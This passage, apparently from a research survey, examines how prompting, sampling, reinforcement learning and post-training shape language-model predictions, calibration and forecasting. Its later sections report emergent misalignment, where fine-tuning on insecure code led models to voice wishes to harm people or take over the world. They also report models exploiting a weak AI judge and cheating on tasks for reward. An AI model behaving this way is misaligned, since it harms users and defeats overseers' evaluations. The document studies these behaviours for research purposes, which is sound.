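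The vote makes play worse when players make the same mistake. If the 60% who blunder all fall into the same trap, lowering the temperature makes the model fall into it more often.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move, three different blunders | Chance of the best move, one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model sampled at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player if every player is equally likely to have made each move in the data, because the model's expected result is then the average of the players' results. They also used Stockfish to estimate where the chess models' improvement came from. Lowering the 1000 model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions,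 probably ones where players often blunder.

To explain the 1500 model's failure, the researchers measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variation in the data with higher rating caps. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player by more than random slips. This is plausible, but it rests on only three models. It's also possible that a small network that isn't given the board position might not get much past 1500, whatever its data.

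Lowering the temperature doesn't train the model further or give it a goal. But the output is no longer a fair prediction of any one author, which complicates the question of who wrote it. In the example, the best move is chosen with only 40% of the probability because the other 60% is split among other moves. Similarly, even if the model thinks the author is probably human, it could output a misaligned AI's text if that text is very predictable and the human authors' texts vary. Nobody seems to have tested this.

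### Cancelling errors, choosing experts and combining skills

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways besides cancelling errors that a model can outperform the experts it learned from. It can pick the right expert for each question, or combine different experts' skills. To test all three, they invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, had simulated experts write paragraphs about it, and trained small language models on the paragraphs.

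In the test of error cancelling, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. With 100 experts and a temperature of zero, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, models in this test did about as well as a single expert.

Picking the right expert doesn't require independent mistakes. It requires people to write more about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the condition is

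$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0,$$

where $r$ is how well each expert answers a question and $g$ is each expert's share of the writing about it. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of medical questions correctly and 30% of legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse. Each gets 60% overall. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, of the time in both fields. If they write equally about everything, it gets only 60%. In the experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew 1% of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their subjects.

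Combining skills was much harder. Questions such as where the author of a certain book was born required two facts that no single expert knew together. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Letting it write out the intermediate fact raised its accuracy to over 60%, because each step was then a question that some expert could answer.

These results help distinguish outperforming the best author in the data from producing something nobody has written. A model that cancels errors or picks experts can beat every individual author on a whole exam, even though someone in the data had already given each of its correct answers. Only combining skills produced new answers. Abreu and colleagues add that their classification does not cover discovering a skill that no expert had. The chess researchers likewise warn that cancelling errors is not evidence that a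 model can find solutions beyond human experts.

### Prompts that ask for quality

A prompt can also help the model pick an expert to imitate, as the "Professor Smith" prompt did when it made an early model's answers more truthful. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI found that Codex, an early programming model, wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap between buggy and clean prompts grew with the size of the model, because a larger model is better at matching the quality of its prompt, good or bad.

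Naming an expert in the prompt often doesn't make a post-trained model more accurate. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found that adding a role didn't improve accuracy overall. Post-training already pushes such a model toward correct answers, so an expert's name changes little, and it can't supply facts the model never learned.

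The effect of conditioning on high ratings is harder to assess because the chess records contained no ratings, so a user can't prompt those models for a strong player. The Decision Transformer's score targets are the closest test, and they worked well when luck had little effect on the results.

The most useful words in a prompt may not mention quality. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave a small base model, Qwen3-4B, 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. It solved 10.0% of them per attempt. When they forced its answers to begin with "Alright", it solved 13.2%. They chose that word because a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning nearly always began its answers that way. Other researchers had traced such openings to the models' training data. "Alright" seems to work because it resembles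 the start of a long, careful solution the model has seen, so the openings that work probably differ between models.

### Better sampling from a base model

Changing how software draws text from a base model can help more than changing the prompt. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a method called power sampling. Ordinary low temperature raises the probability of each next token to a power. Power sampling raises the probability of the whole answer to a power instead:

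$$p_{\text{power}}(\text{answer}) \propto p(\text{answer})^{\alpha}.$$

These can favour opposite choices, even though they sound equivalent. Suppose a solution can begin with step A or step B. Step A leads to one complete answer with 40% probability, and step B leads to three answers with 20% each. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each step, 40% for A and 60% for B, and starts with A 31% of the time. Power sampling with $\alpha = 2$ squares the probability of each complete answer and starts with A 57% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a first step that leads to one very likely answer over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

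No computer can list every possible answer, so the method approximates the result by repeated rewriting. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. Software then picks a random point in the answer so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The software tends to keep the more probable version, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each one. After ten attempts, the model writes the next block. The experiments used $\alpha = 4$. On mathematics problems, the method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

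The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last row is a version of the model that developers trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

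A base model with no extra training did nearly as well as the trained model in mathematics and better in programming, which the training hadn't covered. But about three quarters of the improvement in mathematics came from low temperature alone, which requires no extra computation.

Later tests by Zhang, Lu and colleagues were less favourable to power sampling. On fairly easy mathematics problems, it beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 by two to four points for three base models, but was roughly 8 to 12 points behind reinforcement learning. On the AIME problems, it did no better overall than always taking the most probable token. Its answers also ended in repetition about twice as often as ordinary samples, perhaps because repetitive text is very probable. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) proposes concentrating the rewriting where the model is uncertain, but a similar idea didn't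 help when Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried it on the AIME problems.

Power sampling works to the extent that correct reasoning is more probable than incorrect reasoning, so it should fail when mistakes are shared, as the chess vote does. It also favours probable text, so if the proof of an open problem depends on a step that hardly anyone would think of, power sampling will make the model less likely to produce that step.

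### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers because it greatly improves models' mathematics and programming. The training may teach the model new skills, or it may get the model to use skills it already had, which researchers call elicitation. The difference matters for careful conditioning because a better prompt or sampling method might replace training that elicits existing skills, but couldn't replace training that teaches new ones.

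Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning elicits abilities the base model already has. They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version.

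A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero.

| | One attempt | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

One objection is that a model with many attempts could guess the right number through bad reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems on an easier test. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with correct reasoning at least once. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed a similar pattern.

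The training method helps explain the result. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts will include a success less than 1% of the time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix this. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. So training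 can take a model beyond its starting ability, but here the new ideas probably came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model adds ability.

Reinforcement learning without a teacher seems better at combining skills than at inventing them. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. The models also handled larger sets and forms of expression that weren't in their training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems joined in pairs solved 69% of problems joined in threes, compared with 40% after ordinary training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a model needs the basic skills first. These results don't prove that the base models could never have produced the same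 combinations.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues let the Qwen3-4B base model write the AIME answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at only 4% of tokens. The mixture solved 18.4% of problems per attempt, compared with 19.3% for the trained model and 10.0% for the base model. With 256 attempts it solved 67.5%, more than the trained model's 61.4%. So most of the gain comes from a small share of tokens, and a user can't get it by prompting because finding those tokens required the trained model.

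Small improvements in such decisions can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. The mixed answers had about 6,200 tokens, so about 250 were substitutions. If, as a simplification, a solution required 250 decisions that all had to be right, a model that got each one right 99% of the time would succeed in about 8% of attempts, and one that got each right 99.9% of the time would succeed in about 78%. With 2,500 decisions, the first model would succeed about once in 80 billion attempts and the second still about 8% of the time. In a sense, the second model has no new skill, but in practice it can solve a problem that the first never will, so on long tasks there is almost no difference between adding ability and drawing out ability the model already has.

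### The problems that AI solved in 2026

By 2026, AI had proved mathematical results that no one had proved before. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checked code.

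The companies have said little about how they trained these systems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied hundreds of further results in October, says the results came from an internal model and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, but doesn't describe the training. Yue and colleagues name large-scale reinforcement learning as the main driver of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, so the new one probably relied on it too.

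It is also unclear how far the Navier–Stokes proof went beyond text the model had seen. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Alpöge and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on those drafts.

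OpenAI supplemented prediction with both reinforcement learning and a group of agents, which ran for about 88 hours to produce its Navier–Stokes proof. A fair test of prediction alone would give the base version of such a model the same problems and the same amount of computation, with the best available prompts and sampling. OpenAI released reasoning summaries, compute estimates and figures on how many problems the model had attempted with its October results, but no such comparison.

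## GPT-4 before and after post-training: measuring calibration

Careful conditioning depends on a model's probabilities, and post-training can distort them. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) shows this in a well-known pair of plots. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from part of MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and compared the probability the model gave each answer letter with how often that letter was right. Before post-training the two matched almost exactly, with a calibration error of 0.007. After post-training the error was 0.074, about ten times as large. These figures are dated and cover only one model on one kind of question.

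The measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by the model's confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are correct, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 30 are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a second model that gave all 100 of those answers 70% confidence would have an error of zero, because 70 are correct. The Brier score accounts for this. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.205 and the second 0.21, so the first makes slightly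 better predictions despite being worse calibrated.

A predictor can be calibrated about the next token, the answer to a question, the statistics of a long text, or events in the world. Each needs its own test, and models do much better on some than on others.

### The next token

Researchers test a model's calibration on tokens by running it on text it hasn't seen and checking whether the tokens it gives a 30% chance appear 30% of the time. Base models generally do well at this on ordinary text. The same test works for knowledge when questions are multiple choice, because the model can answer with a single token, the letter of an option.

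*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on such multiple-choice questions. The large ones were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and examples in the prompt helped. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. The largest model chose that option too rarely, even after 20 examples. Comparing the listed answers seems to be easier for a model than judging whether any of them is right.

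Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model post-trained with human feedback. It looked very badly calibrated, because reward training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two possible answers, that setting lowers a 99% probability to 86%. The training had apparently exaggerated the model's confidence fairly uniformly. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature can't fix. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022.

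### The answer to a question

Outside multiple-choice tests, one answer can take many forms, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration over meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, the largest group should be right for 70% of the questions with that confidence.

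In more than 650 tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones, although their answers were less accurate.

Nobody trains base models to be calibrated, but Nakkiran and colleagues have a plausible explanation for their calibration. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time. If there are two possible answers, lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the average log loss from about 0.70 to 0.67. Pretraining should find an improvement like this if it is easy to learn. But to make it, the network has to estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer, which is easy for a question like the capital of France but hard for a long calculation.

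Step-by-step reasoning spoiled calibration on mathematics. Base models became underconfident because their solutions reached many different answers, while the most common one was usually right. (Taking the most common answer also helped the chess models.) Predicting a year's research is much more like doing a long calculation than answering a trivia question, so the good results on short answers may not carry over.

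Post-trained models were often overconfident, but this depended on the kind of post-training. The researchers compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a third version, which had also been trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Unlike training on pairs, imitation uses log loss, as pretraining does. *Know When You're Wrong* likewise contrasts imitation with reinforcement learning, which it finds harms calibration. It proposes repairing the damage by following reinforcement learning with imitation training on the model's own outputs.

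Users can also ask a post-trained model to state its confidence in words. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and early Claude models, these statements were typically better calibrated than the models' token probabilities.

### Long texts

If a model's text resembles human text, both should be about equally predictable to the model. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2 was as uncertain about each word of human text as if it were choosing among 23.7 equally likely words, but that this figure rose to 61.2 on its own long outputs. They also proved that a model with a very small error per word can still write long texts whose statistics are quite different from those of human text, because each odd word becomes part of the context for the next.

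In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether this problem shrinks as models get larger, using models with up to 72 billion parameters and samples of up to 1,024 tokens. For encyclopedia articles and stories, the error barely fell. They fitted it to a power of model size and found an exponent of around −0.05 to −0.13. At −0.1, reducing the error tenfold would take a model ten billion times larger. For computer code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same reduction would take a model roughly 2,000 times larger.

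Their explanation is that a model has learned little about what follows a word it has seen only once. If it writes such a word, the text after it can go wrong. Prose has so many rare words that more training data keeps adding new ones, while code has fewer.

Lowering the temperature and post-training both reduce the drift, but they also make the model worse at predicting human text. Some of the largest post-trained models overcorrect, and their text varies too little. Cao and colleagues proved that the drift can in theory be corrected without making the model's predictions worse, but their procedure is impractical.

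This is a difficulty for the 2023 proposal because a model's documents become less like human ones as they get longer, and a year of imagined research would run far beyond 1,024 tokens. The drift may also change which author the model predicts, since slightly strange text is evidence that its writer is strange.

### Coherence with imagined data

A predictor that follows Bayes' rule shouldn't learn anything from data it generates itself. In the earlier example of a fair coin and a biased one, the chance of heads after three heads was 84.1%. If the predictor generates one more toss and it is heads, its next prediction rises to 86.5%. If the toss is tails, the prediction falls to 71.5%. The average of these two predictions, weighted by how often the predictor generates each result, is still 84.1%. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

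*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests whether a language model's average prediction stays the same as the model adds its own outputs to the context. The paper motivates the test with a drug trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients. To decide whether to stop early, the company asks a model to generate the remaining results one at a time, adding each to the context before generating the next. If the average prediction shifts along the way, the model has added information that nobody collected, and the company's decision may depend on the order in which it filled in the patients.

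On simple artificial data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated the martingale property in some settings. Their predictions stayed stable over short runs of data they had generated themselves but drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more real data in the way Bayes' rule requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that the models don't learn from prompts in a Bayesian way.

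This conclusion is a little too strong. The property holds only if the order of the records doesn't matter. The company knows this about its patients, but a model trained on web text may allow for trends, because lists on the web often have them. Such a model can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still fail the test. The practical warning still applies, because a user who has a model predict a series of imaginary experiments could get a trend that comes only from the model.

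### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued that good calibration makes some falsehoods unavoidable. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Leaving out some small terms, it is

$$\text{rate of false statements} \ge \text{share of facts seen only once} - \text{miscalibration}.$$

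Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data give a birthday that appears only once. An old statistical rule implies that about 20% of the birthday statements in new text from the same sources will be about birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to produce statements about unseen birthdays just as often. It can only guess the dates, so nearly all of these statements, and about 20% of its birthday statements overall, will be false. The model could avoid this by mentioning only birthdays it has read, but then it would no longer match how people write.

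The sequel, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), extends the argument to other kinds of error. It shows that a base model makes errors at least roughly twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. It also explains why post-trained models keep guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. The authors suggest announcing a penalty for mistakes. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

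For careful conditioning, the first result means that a prompt implying an honest expert won't stop the model from inventing facts. A real expert who gives a colleague's birthday usually knows it, so she states it without hedging. The model correctly predicts her confident tone but has to guess the date. It also has to guess the measurements in an imaginary laboratory report, which can look exactly like real data.

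### Forecasting events

Events in the world provide a harder test, because nobody knows the outcome when the model answers. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews results from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. In summer 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122 and GPT-4o 0.133. The median forecast of a group from the general public scored 0.121, and expert forecasters together scored 0.096. Later reasoning models such as o3 did better than their predecessors in forecasting contests, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

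Lee and colleagues also report that models' forecasts were often incoherent. When exactly one of several events had to happen, the probabilities the models gave often didn't sum to 100%. One contest winner improved its forecasts by also asking its model about related outcomes. If the question was whether the economy would first shrink in autumn, for instance, it also asked about summer and winter.

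Testing on past events is faster but lets later facts leak in. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replayed 216 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Nine open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, all older than the events, forecast each question twice, first without sources and then with a searchable archive of Reddit posts from before a cutoff date. The cutoff was usually a few weeks before the question closed.

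Without the archive, five of the nine models had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50%, and the best scored 0.214. The archive improved eight of the nine, with a best score of 0.179. It made forecasts worse on questions such as whether a song would reach number one, where the models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence. Llama 3.1 8B picked the right outcome 60% of the time with the archive, down from 66%, but its Brier score improved because it was less confident when it was wrong.

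The reported improvement from searching is probably overstated, because Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which an automated check, given the outcome, had found strong evidence in the archive. Scores from different tests also aren't comparable. In the original pool of questions, 83% of the answers were "no", so forecasting a 17% chance of "yes" every time would have scored about 0.14. The final set was balanced between "yes" and "no", which removed that advantage.

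HINDCAST doesn't compare any model with its base version, so it can't show how post-training affects forecasts. But Lee and colleagues cite work by Turtel and others in which reinforcement learning on questions with known outcomes improved forecasts. In one of those studies, a 14-billion-parameter model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and was better calibrated. Rewarding only correct answers creates no incentive to report accurate confidence, but a reward based on the Brier score does, because that score is strictly proper.

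Such training corrects the probabilities that a model states about events, but it doesn't restore the base model's predictions of text, because the reward depends only on the forecast. A model could therefore forecast events very well and still predict poorly what a human researcher would write next.

### Prompts with no frequency to check

Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so a good average can hide complete failure on a few of them. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers at 90% confidence. It is right on 90% of the 9,990 ordinary questions and wrong on all ten strange ones. Its overall accuracy is 89.91%, so its calibration error is less than 0.001.

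Kadavath and colleagues saw calibration fail in this way on a small scale. They trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, the largest models were very well calibrated on new trivia but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, programming and story completion, where they were mostly underconfident. Adding those three tasks to the training improved calibration on school mathematics problems, which were still left out. But the model went from underconfident to overconfident on these problems, so nobody could have known which way to correct its confidence without the right answers.

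The prompts in the 2023 proposal are stranger than that, and there is no collection of solved alignment problems in which to count how many had human authors. Pretraining also does little to correct the probability that matters most, the one the model gives to a misaligned AI author before it reads the prompt. Suppose the right figure is 1 in 10,000 and the model's figure is 1 in 100. Even if every training document revealed whether its author was a misaligned AI, this mistake would add only about 0.01 to the average loss on a whole document, while a single fifty-fifty choice between two words adds 0.69. Yet the same mistake multiplies the odds of a misaligned author by about a hundred, whatever the prompt.

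A user can test whether a model's probabilities are coherent even without observed frequencies to compare them with. The probabilities for a human author, an aligned AI and a misaligned AI should sum to one and stay the same when the user rewords the question. Failing these tests would be a good reason to distrust the model, but passing would prove much less, because 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are equally coherent answers.

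## Whether a post-trained assistant is still a predictor

Post-training might change more than calibration. An assistant could still be a predictor, permanently conditioned on a helpful author, or training could have turned it into an agent with its own aim. This matters because careful prompts can steer a predictor but may do little to control an agent.

The question arises mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that this training only selects a condition on the pretrained distribution. If so, reward training would be a convenient extension of prompting. It's hard to write a prompt that means "a text experts would rate as careful", but developers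 can reward such texts.

### Two routes to an agent

The hypothesis could fail if training repurposes the planning machinery that a base model needs to predict people who plan. Training for helpfulness might first select a prediction of a very helpful person. But predicting a whole person includes details that earn no reward, such as their typing errors and what they had for lunch. Further training could remove these details and connect the planning machinery directly to the model's outputs, so that the network itself plans instead of predicting a person who plans.

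The other route depends on simplicity, as in the paperclip argument. Reward training has to store the model's condition in the weights instead of supplying it in a prompt, and a full description of what raters want could be long. An agent with a simple aim could store less because it can work out what earns reward when it needs to.

Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They think it is more likely to hold if the order in which a network learns things matters a lot, because reward training starts from a model that is already a predictor. Developers can help keep the model a predictor by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reward training, or by penalising the model for moving away from the base model.

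### Reward as evidence

That penalty is also the basis of the best theoretical argument for the hypothesis, from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the base model's probability for a text $x$, $\pi(x)$ the trained model's probability, and $r(x)$ the reward. Training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

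The second term measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model, and $\beta$ sets how much that costs. The best possible model turns out to be

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the second equation for $r(x)$ and substituting the result into the first gives

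$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the distance in the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

This has the same form as Bayes' rule. The base model supplies the starting probabilities, and $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Suppose the base model gives one answer 70% and another 30%, and only the less likely answer earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the less likely answer has a weight of 0.3 × 7.39, or 2.22, against 0.7 for the other, so its probability rises to 76%. Raising it to 100% would earn more reward, but the penalty would increase by more than the reward.

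A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change. The last column of the table gives the case where the only rewarded text has a one-in-a-million probability under the base model.

| $\beta$ | Factor for a reward of 1 | Rewarded text starts at 30% | Rewarded text starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 54% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 76% | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 99.9% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | above 99.9% | 99.8% |

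The danger of asking for too much remains even if the hypothesis is true. If only a misaligned AI would write the text that earns the reward, a weak penalty makes that AI the likely author, just as an extreme prompt does. Hubinger and colleagues recommend capping the reward, which also limits the size of the update. Better still, developers could ask people for the probability that a text has some property and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. With $\beta = 1$, training would then multiply the text's base probability by the probability people gave.

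It can also be hard to tell which condition a reward selects. The condition is clear when the reward is for images with a cat in them, but a reward for images that raters find beautiful could select a more beautiful world, one rater's particular taste, or a photographer who flatters raters. Likewise, training for helpfulness might select "a very helpful AI" or "an AI pretending to be helpful".

### Where the equivalence breaks down

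The result describes the best possible model under a penalty, but real training differs from this in several ways. Without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on whichever text has the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

In theory, a very weak penalty is harmless when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the penalty's weight $\beta$ approaches zero, the best model approaches the base model conditioned on being right. Suppose the base model gives 70% to a wrong answer, 20% to one correct answer and 10% to another. In the limit, the best model gives the two correct answers 67% and 33%, keeping their original ratio. But a model that always gives the more common correct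 answer earns the same reward. Its penalty is larger, but with $\beta$ at 0.001 this lowers its total score by only 0.0004 relative to the conditioned model, which noise in training could easily hide.

Some developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training models to reason, leaves it out on the grounds that long reasoning can take a model far from its starting point anyway. Developers can also limit how far a model moves from its starting point by stopping training early. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the mathematical result carries over to early stopping, though they think the practical difference may be small. Neither safeguard limits the distance much in a long training run that has no penalty and continues for as long as the reward rises.

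Optimisation is also imperfect. Training often settles on one successful style and stops exploring others. Korbak and colleagues add that the model's architecture may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. They also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities in RLHF, such as how reward grows with distance from the base model.

A penalty doesn't fix a bad reward, either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a weak AI judge, with no penalty and with penalties of four strengths. In every case the model learned to exploit the judge, according to a stronger judge not used in training. This is consistent with the conditioning hypothesis, because a predictor conditioned on a weak judge's approval should produce text that exploits the judge's weaknesses.

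Even if training reached the optimum exactly, the most important gap would remain, because the formula specifies the probabilities the model gives to texts on its training prompts but not how the network computes them. A network could arrive at the same probabilities by predicting what a helpful person would write or by working out what earns reward. Only its behaviour on unfamiliar prompts would reveal the difference, so answering the question requires evidence about how trained models generalise.

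### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues collected much of this evidence in February 2026. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about that character. If the Assistant gives a certain answer, characters who would give it become more probable and the others less. Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further.

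This claim is looser than the conditioning hypothesis. It allows post-training to teach new abilities, such as the syntax for using a software tool, as long as the network represents them as things the Assistant can do. Marks and colleagues think the strict view, that fine-tuning is the same as conditioning, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

The best evidence for the persona account is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, and the models' answers in conversations unrelated to code began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world. On the persona account, the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant starts with a 1% chance of being malicious. Suppose also that a malicious programmer adds an unrequested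 security flaw half the time, and a well-meaning one does so 1% of the time. One insecure answer then raises the chance that the Assistant is malicious to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%.

The same reasoning explains why inoculation prompting works. Developers keep the insecure code in the training data but change the request to ask for it. A well-meaning programmer would also write insecure code if asked, so the example is no longer evidence of malice, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

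One model trained to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Another learned to answer like the good Terminator from the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator from that film.

Models trained on thousands of insecure answers behave maliciously more often than before, but still only rarely, whereas the invented figures above imply that malice should be almost certain. The probability may be spread over other characters who write bad code, such as careless or sarcastic ones, or the training may approximate Bayes' rule poorly.

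Most of these experiments trained models to imitate examples, with the same log loss as pretraining, so it is less surprising that the results look like conditioning. But reward training can have a similar effect. Models that learned to cheat on tasks for reward have also become more misaligned in other situations.

### Shared features and a secret goal

Research on networks' internal activity gives the theory more direct support. Researchers can break this activity into "features" that respond to particular ideas. In GPT-4o, one feature that controlled emergent misalignment also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for holding back one's thoughts was active both when the Assistant withheld information and in stories about characters withholding information.

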